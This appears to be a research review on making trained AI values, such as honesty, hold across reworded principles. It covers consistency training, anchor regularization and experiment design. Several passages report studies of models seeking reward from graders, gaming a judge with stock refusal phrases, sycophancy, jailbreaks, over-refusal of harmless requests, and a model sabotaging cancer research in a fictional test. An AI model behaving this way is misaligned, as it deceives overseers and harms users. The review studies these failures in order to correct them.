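An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. In each environment, the simulated learner either reasons about reward or uses a local skill. Each approach improves with practice, both in that environment and in similar ones. If reasoning about reward has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills, it dominates once there are enough environments. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes.

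The model's result depends largely on these assumptions. One is that learning a task doesn't help a learner that reasons about reward, which the post itself calls unrealistic. A commenter added that arithmetic also generalizes well but isn't a form of reward-seeking, so how broadly a strategy applies doesn't show whether it is harmful.

The evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is also mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught a model what its grader liked and what another authority liked, and found that later versions from the same training run sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this by comparing the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Neither experiment compared more and less varied training. A trait that spreads across environments can also be a good one,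 as when Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded truthfulness, fairness and similar traits in areas such as health, science and education.

The prediction is about environments and should apply only weakly to paraphrases. New environments often require new skills, so local skills become less useful relative to reward-seeking as environments are added. But paraphrases of an honesty principle all call for the same honest answer, so honesty works as well as reward-seeking under all of them, and adding more gives neither an advantage.

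This could change if the wordings drift in meaning. Suppose a grader judges each response by the wording in the prompt, and rewards bluntness under one wording and reassurance under another. A model that worked out what the grader rewards would succeed every time, but a consistently frank model would succeed only some of the time. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward, but drifting wordings could have a similar effect there if the model sees them, because the simplest rule that fits all the examples may be to do whatever the system prompt asks. A model that learned this rule would flatter the bakery owner if a business told it to. Both cases are inferences from the theory, which covers varied environments rather than varied wording.

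### When a small, checked pool should win

No published experiment appears to compare a small, checked pool of paraphrases with a large, unchecked one. The arithmetic and the nearest experiments suggest that the small pool should do better under these conditions:

- **The unchecked wordings lean the same way.** With the spread assumed for the error formula, ten checked wordings with no average drift do as well as a hundred unchecked ones with an average drift of three percentage points. In the example above, the pool falls 20 points short of the canonical wording.
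- **The wording is hidden.** Variety then helps only by averaging, and ten independent phrasings already provide most of that benefit.
- **The filter is unreliable, or hard requests are scarce.** A weak pool then leaves more bad examples in the data or loses more of the cases that the developer needs.
- **The grader's standard changes with the wording.** Each faulty paraphrase then rewards the model for adapting to the prompt.

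A large pool of wordings is easier to justify when the wordings are visible, and so could become cues, and when the developer can confirm that they elicit the same behaviour. Even then, there is little point in adding phrasings that rarely elicit the attribute. Overly wide randomization caused a similar problem in robotics, where it kept robots from learning to push a box.

The number of responses a developer can grade can therefore determine how many wordings to use. A developer who can grade 2,000 responses could measure about 24 wordings, each to within a standard error of five points. Those wordings should differ in sentence structure and format as well as vocabulary.

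## Can agreement across wordings be trained directly without losing sensitivity to meaning?

Training on a pool of wordings rewards a good response under each one, and the developer hopes that agreement between wordings will follow. Consistency training instead measures the disagreement and penalizes it. For a request x and two wordings w and w′ of the same principle, training minimizes

task loss + λ · d( pθ(· | w, x), pθ(· | w′, x) )

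Here d is a distance between the model's outputs under the two wordings, and λ is the weight given to agreement. *Position* (2026), which argues for making self-consistency a training goal, applies the same idea to inputs that differ in irrelevant facts about the user or in misleading cues. The penalty makes sense only when the wording is in the model's input.

Ordinary training on varied wordings already includes a mild version of this penalty. Suppose the right frankness score is y under every wording, and the model produces f₁, …, f_K with average f̄. Then

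average of (f_k − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + variance of the f_k

The loss already includes the variance, which measures disagreement between wordings, with a weight of 1. Adding λ times the variance raises that weight to 1 + λ. If the developer has a good response for every wording, the extra term penalizes disagreement more heavily but doesn't change the goal. The term is more useful when there is no target response, because it can be computed from the model's outputs alone.

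Without a target, however, a model can reach perfect agreement by giving the same answer to every question. A model that tells every bakery owner that the plan is ready for the bank has a distance of zero. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this failure in a model that answers yes-or-no questions about medical images. When the researchers trained it using only a penalty for answering paraphrases of a question differently, it learned to answer "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance. They fixed this by adding a loss for wrong answers.

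### Does the extra term beat plain variety?

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared several methods on ordinary language tasks, using four models from two families. One method trained on many phrasings of each instruction. Another added a penalty for differences between the output probabilities for different phrasings. A third added a contrastive term, which pulls together the model's internal representations of equivalent prompts.

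Training on varied wordings alone raised average accuracy the most. Adding loss terms to encourage agreement rarely gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness, and the gains didn't carry over to test data that differed from the training data. The output penalty produced agreement only on data similar to the training data, and the contrastive term aligned the representations of answer labels instead of those of prompts.

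Sadrieh also found that a single phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variability for a given example came from the combination of that example with a particular phrasing. By analogy, one honesty wording might produce a frank reply about the bakery and a flattering one about a friend's poem, while another did the reverse. Dropping the weakest wording from the pool wouldn't fix this inconsistency.

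Part of the problem may be how training combines the gradients from different phrasings. Averaging them cancelled about a fifth of their total size. At least two phrasings gave gradients of opposite sign for 57% of the trainable parameters, but this figure is less informative because random signs would also disagree often. Two random signs differ half the time, and five include a disagreement 94% of the time.

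For each parameter, Sadrieh's method finds the direction most gradients point in and averages only the gradients that agree with it. This method and a close variant nearly halved the variation per example in fully fine-tuned models and lowered accuracy only slightly. Neither adds a penalty to the loss, and Sadrieh tested them on tasks with definite answers, not on values.

### Copying the response to a trusted prompt

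Agreement is safer when one of the two prompts supplies a fixed target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, paired a clean prompt with a wrapped version of it. The wrapping was either a user's mistaken opinion or a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals. They compared two ways of making the model treat both prompts alike:

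- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on outputs. The model answers the clean prompt, and the researchers then fine-tune it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt.
- Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. It minimizes the average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖² over the model's layers and over the final stretch of text that both prompts share. The clean activations h₀ come from the model before training and stay fixed.

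The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but BCT stopped many more jailbreaks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the success rate of attacks on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two benchmarks, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. However, the model answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful after BCT (75.5%) than after ACT (88.3%). Combining the methods gave almost the same result as BCT alone.

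Similar outputs didn't require similar activations. When Irpan and colleagues applied BCT to a small Gemma model, the activations for the clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart, even as the model learned to resist the user's opinion.

A developer could use BCT for honesty by treating the canonical wording as the clean prompt. The model would answer the bakery question under that wording, and training would pair the same reply with each paraphrase. A weak paraphrase could no longer produce weak responses, which removes one of the main drawbacks of a large pool. But the model would also learn to give the same reply under a paraphrase whose meaning had drifted, so it would practice ignoring the principle's content.

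Copying also preserves any flaws in the original response, so Irpan and colleagues kept only the jailbreak examples in which the model refused the clean request. They warn that the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested that danger at the UK AI Security Institute. They applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT, to 108 models they had deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. The methods usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but they tended to make sycophancy worse. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs.

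This conflicts with the sycophancy results of Irpan and colleagues. The starting models may explain the difference, because Africa and Mani began with models trained to confirm users' answers. They hypothesize that training for agreement across wordings suppresses behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and strengthens behaviour that is already stable. If so, a model that already flatters users under every wording of an honesty principle would flatter them more reliably after this training.

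Agreement may also explain less of the improvement than it seems to. Most of the seven methods have the model generate new training answers and select or refine them. Africa and Mani found that fine-tuning on the model's own answers, without any selection, explained much of the drop in reward hacking and emergent misalignment.

### When agreement pulls the better variant down

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, studied what happens when a developer can grade some versions of a prompt more reliably than others. A program can check a multiple-choice answer, but an open-ended answer needs a judge model, which makes mistakes that training can exploit. Let R_a be the failure rate on the checkable version, called the anchor, and R_o the failure rate on the open-ended one. A standard symmetric penalty gives the loss

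½(R_a + R_o) + (λ/4)(R_a − R_o)²

Suppose the model fails 10% of anchors and 50% of open-ended prompts, and λ is 5. The loss is the mean failure rate plus λ times the variance of the two rates, or 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. If the anchor failure rate rises to 20% and nothing else changes, the loss falls to 0.35 + 0.1125 = 0.4625. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the model worse at the task it does well. At the starting gap of 0.4, a small rise in anchor failures lowers the loss whenever λ exceeds 1/0.4 = 2.5.

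Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR) replaces the penalty with λ(R_o − R_a)² and treats the anchor's reward, R_a, as a constant when computing the gradient, so the penalty affects only the open-ended version. If the open-ended version does worse than the anchor, AIR reinforces its successful responses. If its rewards are suspiciously higher than the anchor's, AIR pushes them down, since the model may be exploiting the judge.

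Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 14B on harmful requests, moral dilemmas and school mathematics. Each problem appeared in several versions, such as a multiple-choice question and a role-play jailbreak. They compared AIR with the symmetric penalty and with two standard reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and GSPO, which score several responses to the same prompt against each other. The table shows group accuracy (the percentage of problems for which the model got every version right) under GRPO. A different model and procedure produced the unfamiliar prompts.

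| Test | GRPO | GRPO with symmetric penalty | GRPO with AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, familiar prompts | 71.2 | 35.4 | 84.6 |
| Moral dilemmas, familiar prompts | 34.3 | 7.2 | 59.9 |
| Mathematics, familiar prompts | 64.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 |
| Safety, unfamiliar prompts | 13.7 | 8.8 | 60.8 |
| Moral dilemmas, unfamiliar prompts | 14.7 | 3.7 | 47.8 |
| Mathematics, unfamiliar prompts | 40.7 | 42.5 | 61.1 |

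Averaged over the three subjects, AIR raised group accuracy by 12.71 percentage points on familiar prompts and 33.49 points on unfamiliar ones. The symmetric penalty did the most damage on safety and moral dilemmas, where the judge is least reliable, and little damage on mathematics, where a program can check most versions. With GSPO, AIR's average gain on unfamiliar prompts was 24.55 points, although the mathematics score fell slightly.

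In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge for open-ended safety prompts with a rule that rewarded stock refusal phrases such as "I am sorry". The model trained with GRPO alone learned to earn nearly the full reward without becoming safer. The model trained with AIR also earned the reward, but a stricter judge rated its responses much safer.

These versions differ in format and framing, not in the wording of a principle, so the gains may not carry over to a wording pool. Applying AIR to honesty would require questions with checkable answers. For example, a developer could ask a yes-or-no question about whether 400 customers a day is plausible in a village of 900. But a model that answers "no" might still say nothing about the figure when the owner asks for general feedback. AIR also compares success rates rather than individual responses, so the model could succeed equally often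 under two wordings while failing on different requests.

The weight also needs tuning. When Wang and colleagues made it too large, overall accuracy fell, perhaps because the model began to ignore important differences between versions.

### Agreement between stated principles and behaviour

A model can state a principle well and still act against it, like Baines and colleagues' models, which recited a charter and then chose the cheapest crew. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train a model's stated rules and its behaviour to agree. They ask the model how it handles a category of requests, such as those involving discrimination, and separately give it a real request from that category. A jury of models scores whether the response fits the stated rule. Reinforcement learning then changes the rule to match the behaviour, the behaviour to match the rule, or both.

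With Llama 3.1 8B, changing the rules made them much more informative. The researchers gave each rule to another model, which wrote requests that Llama should refuse if the rule was accurate. Llama refused 36% of these requests before training and 92% afterwards. Changing the behaviour instead cut the success rate of harmful requests on a safety benchmark from 15.0% to 0.5%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Changing both gave an intermediate success rate of 3.5% on the safety benchmark and made the rules almost as informative as changing the rules alone did.

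Trivial agreement was a problem here as well. A model that refuses everything and says so is perfectly consistent. So is a model whose rule is so vague that any response fits it, and models often came to use "be safe" as their rule for every situation. To counter this, Pres and colleagues penalized refusals the rule didn't call for, asked models for specific conditions, and used jurors with conflicting ethical views, who tend to disagree about vague rules.

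They also stress that the data must include both requests that a rule applies to and requests that it doesn't. When they tried the method on Qwen 3 8B, the model refused too rarely for the data to distinguish a precise rule from a vague one. If the data contained only flawed business plans, for example, the rule "I criticize every plan" would fit the model's behaviour as well as "I criticize plans that have serious flaws".

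### Pairs that differ in meaning but little in wording

Agreement is the right goal only when two wordings mean the same thing. A small edit can change what a principle requires:

| Principle | Edited version | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users about serious flaws in their plans | Tell users about serious flaws in their plans if they ask | Whether the model volunteers criticism |
| Never deceive users | Never knowingly deceive users | Whether careless overconfidence breaks the rule |
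| Put honesty before kindness | Put kindness before honesty | How the model reviews a friend's bad poem |

The last pair contains exactly the same words, so a developer can't choose pairs for the agreement penalty by counting shared words. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore scores models separately on paraphrases and on small edits that change an object, colour or number.

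Training on such pairs also removes the incentive to give the same reply under every principle. Suppose half the examples put honesty first and call for a frank reply, while the other half pair the same requests with a principle that puts kindness first and call for a gentle one. A model that ignores the principle does best by giving each reply a probability of one half, which yields an average loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A model that uses the principle can bring the loss close to zero. The agreement penalty can then apply within each half, where the principle's meaning is constant.

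In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) vary wording separately from meaning. Their constitutions combine principles with rules for resolving conflicts between values. Each clause has three wordings, and the clauses can appear in five orders. To change the meaning, they reverse only the priority under study and keep the user's request fixed. In one pair of single-sentence instructions, the first tells the model to protect against possible harm "first, even at the cost of a less complete answer", and the second tells it to "give the fully useful answer, even at the cost of some risk". In one request used with such pairs, the user asks how to knock down a wasp nest above the front door.

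Using every combination would give 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 constitutions per request, 15 for each of the two priorities. Responses should put the same value first within each set of 15, but may differ between the sets. A developer could penalize disagreement within each set and train on different target responses for the two sets.

Che and Wu used the design to read a model's priorities, not to train them. They learned a direction in the model's activations for each value, then compared scores along two directions to predict which value a response would favour. The resulting monitor's best score for distinguishing responses that broke a priority from those that kept it was 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

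Reversing the priority between two values doesn't always visibly change a model's responses. For ten pairs of values, many of them involving helpfulness, a judge found that 81% of the Qwen models' responses clearly favoured one value. For six pairs of protective values, such as honesty and privacy, the share was 46%. Training pairs therefore need requests on which the two values conflict.

An older method rewards sensitivity to meaning directly. In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) had a model write principles and their opposites, with several phrasings of each. They sampled responses under contrasting constitutions, then trained the model to make each response more probable under the constitution it was sampled under than under the others. This raises the mutual information between constitution and response, which is zero when the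 response doesn't depend on the constitution.

After training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's summaries beat the original model's in 63% of comparisons under principles it hadn't trained on, or 67% when it could reason first. But pushing too hard for difference, by training too much or without something to keep the model close to its starting point, can turn the outputs into gibberish. The objective also doesn't account for paraphrases, so if two constitutions in a batch meant the same thing, it would still reward the model for telling them apart.

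### Following any principle or keeping one

Whether reversing a principle should change the model's behaviour depends on what the developer wants. If the developer wants honesty to be a fixed value, a business that writes "Put kindness before honesty" shouldn't be able to make the model call the bakery's plan sound. If the developer wants a model that applies whatever principles a business supplies, the same sentence should change its reply.

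Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, pursue the second aim. They collected 125 principles for training and kept 16 others for testing. Each training prompt comes with a randomly drawn constitution. The model writes a draft, critiques it against the constitution's principles and revises it. The first phase uses constitutions of 8 to 15 principles and teaches this format by supervised fine-tuning, with GPT-4.1 writing the critiques and revisions. The second phase uses reinforcement learning to reward revisions that improve on the draft and penalize drafts that are worse than the original model's response.

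The random draw varies the constitution's content as well as its wording, so the model has to read the text to find the right response. The card game worked the same way, because its prompts changed the cards' values.

Bell and colleagues trained five models and had a judge model compare responses under the 16 test principles. The trained models beat the originals, which had the same principles in their system prompts, in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. When the originals were explicitly told to critique and revise, the trained models still won 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons. The advantage mostly extended to medical and financial principles, although one model's result in finance was no better than chance. Human raters also preferred the trained models overall, but slightly less often than the judge did.

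The tests used new principles, not new phrasings of familiar ones, so they don't measure whether the model behaves the same way when a principle is reworded. A model that can apply an unfamiliar principle can probably handle many paraphrases, but it might still apply "be honest" and "do not deceive users" with different strictness. The method also gives the model no particular reason to be honest when its constitution doesn't mention honesty.

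Learning to follow principles did not override the models' existing safety training. When Bell and colleagues supplied a constitution that called for harm, both the original and the trained models complied with harmful requests less than 1% of the time. A model can therefore keep fixed values while following supplied principles, at least when earlier training has firmly established those values.

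A developer who wants honesty to stay fixed but rules about tone or topic to be flexible would need training examples that show the boundary between the two. Some examples could pair a request for a gentler tone in the system prompt with a gentler reply. Others could pair a request for flattery with a reply that stays gentle but still mentions the 400 customers. Reflect-Reasoning doesn't provide this boundary, since it has no explicit way to tell the model which principle takes priority when two conflict.

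## How would one test whether a trained value depends on wording?

Most existing experiments changed something besides the wording of a principle, such as its content, its strength or the amount of training data. A more direct experiment would train groups of models on data that differ in one respect at a time, then test them on requests and phrasings that did not appear in any group's training data.

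### Four groups of models

Suppose the attribute is honesty and every model trains on 8,000 different requests, each with an honest response. Researchers could compare four groups:

| Group | Text in the prompt | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording | One honesty principle throughout | Business plans |
| Paraphrases | A random draw from K wordings of that principle | Business plans |
| Situations | One honesty principle throughout | K kinds of situation, such as business plans, medical questions and the model's own mistakes |
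| Irrelevant prompts | A random draw from K sentences that have nothing to do with honesty | Business plans |

The irrelevant sentences serve as a control, as they did in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Paraphrases might help because the model is trained to be honest under many wordings of the principle, or only because no single phrase appears in every example. If the constant phrase is the only problem, irrelevant sentences should help just as much. They might help more, because a request for honesty already makes honest answers likely, so training has less to change.

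The researchers should run the experiment twice, once with visible wording and once with hidden wording. In the visible version, they can write one set of responses to the business plans and attach different prompts to it, so response quality is identical in the three groups that share these requests. The situations group needs its own responses, which graders should hold to the same standard.

In the hidden version, the wording can affect training only through the responses, so the responses have to differ. The generator receives each group's wording. For the irrelevant-prompt group, it receives one fixed honesty principle plus a random unrelated sentence. The researchers delete all of this text before training. To separate the effect of variety from that of strength, they should resample responses to each request, instead of discarding the request after a bad response, until every group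 has the same share of honest responses and about the same number of tokens. A further run without this matching would show what a developer gets in practice, including any harm from weak paraphrases.

One fixed wording might be unusually good or bad, so the researchers should train separate models on several wordings, as *Training Prompt Matters* did with task prompts. Ten wordings with two training runs each would be a reasonable start. At K = 10, the paraphrase group should use the same ten wordings, so that the experiment compares training on them separately with training on them together.

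The other three groups need several values of K, such as 3, 10, 30 and 100, with five runs at each. Each run should use a new random seed, and a new pool wherever the design allows it. That makes 20 + 3 × 4 × 5 = 80 models for each version and 160 in all, which is practical for small models. Five runs still give limited precision. If the standard deviation of honesty between runs is four points, the difference between two groups has a standard error of 4 × √(2/5), or 2.5 points. A true difference of five points would then be statistically significant in at most about half of such experiments.

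The training schedule has to match as well. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on 48 datasets, with either one instruction template per dataset or many, and tested them on 11 datasets from unfamiliar tasks. Using many templates meant more training steps, so they also trained with one template for the same number of steps, which still gave worse results than using many.

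The most reliable gains came from using a single template in each batch, the set of examples used for one update. On a small Llama model, this raised the score under the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answer. Shuffling the templates freely worked almost as well. These results weaken the case, based on work with robot images, for drawing a new wording for every example.

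The effect also depended on the model. On a larger Llama model, several multi-template methods lowered the worst score, so an experiment on honesty should include more than one model.

### Checking that paraphrases keep the meaning

If a paraphrase changes the principle, a model that follows it correctly will look inconsistent. A common automatic check turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and requires the two lists to be similar. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), which tests robots that follow written instructions, combines this check with a language model as a judge. Of 118 rejected paraphrases, the judge caught 115 and the embedding check caught 3. One rejected paraphrase told the robot to drop an object instead of placing it carefully, yet its embedding had a similarity of 0.93 to the original, where 1 is identical.

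*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple standard for whether a reworded test question keeps its meaning: the correct answer must stay the same, and no necessary information may be lost. A judge model checked samples of every kind of rewording, and three experts also checked the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the rewording kept all the crucial information.

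To check whether paraphrases keep a principle's meaning, researchers could write roughly 20 borderline cases, such as an overconfident forecast, a flattering omission and a flaw that nobody asked about. Several people would apply each wording to every case and decide whether the response complies. A wording would enter the pool only if it led to nearly the same verdicts as the original. "Never deceive users" would fail as a paraphrase of "Everything you tell users should be true", because an honest mistake breaks only the second rule.

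### Holding out whole families of wording

New sentences are a weak test if they resemble the training sentences. *PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used ten language models to write prompts for reasoning and reading tasks, then randomly assigned eight-ninths of them to training and the rest to testing. A Llama 3 model trained on many prompts averaged 87.6% on the test prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points between prompts. Training on a single human-written prompt gave an average of 81.9% and a standard deviation of 4.8 points. This is good evidence for varying task prompts, but because the split was random, most styles in the test had probably also occurred in training.

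A stricter test keeps entire families of wording out of training. For the principle "Everything you tell users should be true", these might include:

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Register | "Whatever you tell folks, make sure it's true" |
| Language | "Todo lo que digas a los usuarios debe ser verdad" |
| Negation | "Nothing you tell users should be untrue" |
| Indirect speech | "The company has said that everything you tell users should be true" |

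Ordinary paraphrasing rarely produces some kinds of rewording. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) counts 4,138 examples of one kind of word substitution, but only 20 of switching a negation and 19 of changing between direct and indirect speech. The paraphrasing prompt in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) includes an instruction to avoid negations. Researchers therefore have to request each kind by name. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) lists 25 types they could use, including a control that leaves the sentence unchanged.

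The test should also include wordings that people wrote. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases written by a language model lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only about 0.4 points, while typing and spacing errors lowered it by 6.5. They suggest that a model may standardize the language as it paraphrases, which would make the questions easier. GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points on the same kind of paraphrase, so the results for one model may not apply to another.

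Some families of wordings may be harder than others regardless of training. To allow for this, the researchers should rotate which family is held out and compare models trained with that family against models trained without it. Suppose models trained with Spanish wordings are honest 88% of the time under those wordings. If models trained without them are honest 86% of the time, honesty has carried over to Spanish almost completely. If the figure is 70%, the models needed Spanish examples to reach 88%.

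All of these families still state a principle, which is a shared cue like the one in the toy model of cue weights. The researchers therefore also need to test with no system prompt and with an unrelated one. For models trained with hidden wording, the test without a principle is the main one.

### Four measures

Let p(w, x) be the probability that a model responds honestly to request x under wording w. In the visible version, w is the wording in the test prompt. In the hidden version, it is the wording behind the model's training data. Four measures are useful:

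- the mean of p(w, x) over all wordings and requests
- the score under the worst wording, averaged over requests
- the spread, meaning the standard deviation between the wordings' averages after removing sampling noise
- the share of requests that receive a dishonest response under at least one wording

Chance distorts every one of these except the mean. Suppose a model is honest exactly 90% of the time under each of 20 wordings, and the researchers run 100 independent trials per wording. The standard error of each wording's score is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or three points. According to a table in Oregon State University's *Publications and Resources on Statistical Process Control (SPC)*, the highest and lowest of 20 draws from a normal distribution are 3.735 standard deviations apart on average. The expected range is therefore

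3.735 × 3 ≈ 11 points

The best wording would typically score about 96% and the worst about 84%, even though all 20 wordings are equally good. With 1,000 trials per wording, the gap between the best and worst would still be about 3.5 points.

To estimate the real spread, the researchers can subtract the variance that sampling produces:

spread² = observed variance between wordings − p(1 − p)/n

If the observed standard deviation is five points and chance alone would produce three, the real spread is about four points, because 25 − 9 = 16. If the wordings in this example had no real differences, the observed standard deviation would still exceed 3.8 points about one time in 20. Researchers can use half of the trials to find the worst wording and the other half to measure it, so that bad luck in the first half doesn't affect the measurement.

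The share of requests that fail under at least one wording needs the most care, because it can be high even when wording has no effect. If each request has an independent 10% chance of failing under each of 20 wordings, about 88% of requests (1 − 0.9²⁰) will fail at least once. Repeating one wording 20 times would give the same figure. Researchers should therefore run that repetition as a baseline and attribute only the failures above it to wording.

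Published evaluations often don't repeat the same prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat their estimate of the effect of rewording as an upper limit. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that 10% to 34% of the variance came from sampling the same model again, enough to be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling noise and the effect of rewording separately, using 10 repeats of one prompt and 30 rewordings. It marks the noise as undefined when a model refuses to answer, because constant refusal could otherwise look like perfect stability.

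Using the same requests under every wording makes comparisons more precise, because differences in the requests' difficulty cancel out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the formulas for these paired comparisons.

Testing more requests doesn't make up for using too few wordings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that the error from choosing one prompt stays the same however many questions an evaluation contains. If true scores have a standard deviation of four points across wordings, a test with one randomly chosen wording has an error of about four points from that choice alone. Averaging over 20 randomly chosen wordings reduces this error to 4/√20, or about 0.9 points.

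This correction matters when the researchers want to draw conclusions about phrasings in general. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, similarly distinguishes performance on a fixed set of test questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. It notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while the main effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. An experiment on honesty should therefore use several judges and compare a sample of their grades with human grades. The judges should see the request and the response but not the principle, because its phrasing might influence them.

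### What a single standard prompt misses

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, a paper from August 2026, took several of these precautions. They reworded harmful requests, not principles, but their measures apply to both. Each of 370 requests appeared in five forms:

- the original English
- a paraphrase, which they made by translating the request into a distant language and back
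- a Chinese translation
- an English sentence with some of its noun phrases in Chinese
- an indirect or hypothetical question

Every model received the same text. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests to which each model gave an unsafe response. The last column shows the percentage of 250 harmless requests that a model answered in their original form but refused in at least one other form.

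| Model | Original form | Worst single form | At least one form | New refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 18.0 |

No form was the most dangerous for every model. Six of the 20 comparisons with the original form were statistically significant, and most of those showed fewer unsafe responses. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, no rewording raised the overall rate of unsafe responses, but different requests failed in different forms, so 27.8% of requests led to an unsafe response in at least one form. A developer who looked only at the mean and the worst wording would not have seen how many requests were affected.

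To measure the noise, Zhou and colleagues sent the original requests to two models five times each at temperature 0, which makes a model choose the most probable next token. DeepSeek-V3's text differed in 98% of the repeats, but neither model changed from a safe response to an unsafe one on any of the 370 requests. Chance therefore explains little of the effect for those two models. The researchers didn't run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the effect was largest.

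Some rewrites lost part of the harmful intent. A judge model rated the intent as preserved in 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions, but in only 82.4% of the indirect questions. Some of the safer responses to indirect questions may therefore be due to milder requests. Counting only the faithful rewrites barely changed the main result, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure falling from 27.8% to 25.9%. But the same model judged both intent and safety, so a misreading could have affected both judgments. An experiment on honesty should use different judges for the two tasks.

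A single wording revealed on average 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five, and three wordings revealed 85%. These figures don't show that three wordings are enough in general, because three of the four rewrites relied on the same Chinese translation system.

The new refusals suggest that rewording can cause errors in both directions. For honesty, the matching control is a set of sound business plans. A model that invents flaws in sound plans under some wordings is also inconsistent, but its criticism would look honest in a test with only bad plans.

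### Checking that the model understood

A model may fail on an unusually worded request simply because it misread the request. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced RiskCueBench to separate misunderstanding from unsafe behaviour. The model first describes a request's action, object, goal, context and format, and receives a score from 0 to 4 for accuracy. It responds to the same request separately. The researchers compare two versions of a request only if the model scored at least 3 on both.

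Across 25 models, 2,335 of 3,000 pairs passed this check. Among those pairs, adding specific context to an abstract harmful request lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 percentage points. Without the check, the drop was 16.4 points, so misunderstanding does not explain the effect.

Three limitations weaken this result. When the researchers required a perfect understanding score, only 766 pairs remained, the drop shrank to 6.4 points, and the statistical test was inconclusive. In an audit weighted towards difficult cases, the benchmark's labels matched people's labels on 77% of refusals but only 40% of overall safety scores. The specific versions also contained more context than the abstract ones, so the comparison doesn't test rewording alone.

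The same check would work for honesty. In a separate conversation, the researchers could ask the model what a given wording requires it to tell the bakery owner. If it correctly explains that the customer figure needs a warning but leaves the warning out of its reply to the owner, it probably didn't misunderstand the wording. The researchers should report results with and without the wordings the model misunderstood, because a business that deploys the model will encounter both misunderstandings and failures to follow wordings the model understands.

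### Names and pronouns

A prompt can also refer to the model in different ways. Kutasov and colleagues found that, after training on documents about Claude's constitution, a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap remained when they added conversations that fitted the constitution well, and it was present even in Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that training had not fully attached the model to the Claude character.

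In a fictional scenario that offers a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was still quite high with Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a different name moves the model away from the character that safety training shaped and towards the AIs it read about in pre-training.

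Neither change is a strict paraphrase. "What does Claude think?" can be read as a request to describe a third party, and a story about an AI with another name could reasonably concern a different character. The researchers also didn't reword the constitution in these comparisons. But businesses often rename their assistants, so a value that weakens when the name changes is a practical problem. Testers should therefore run each honesty test with the model's own name, with an invented name and with no name.

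### Further training and real changes of meaning

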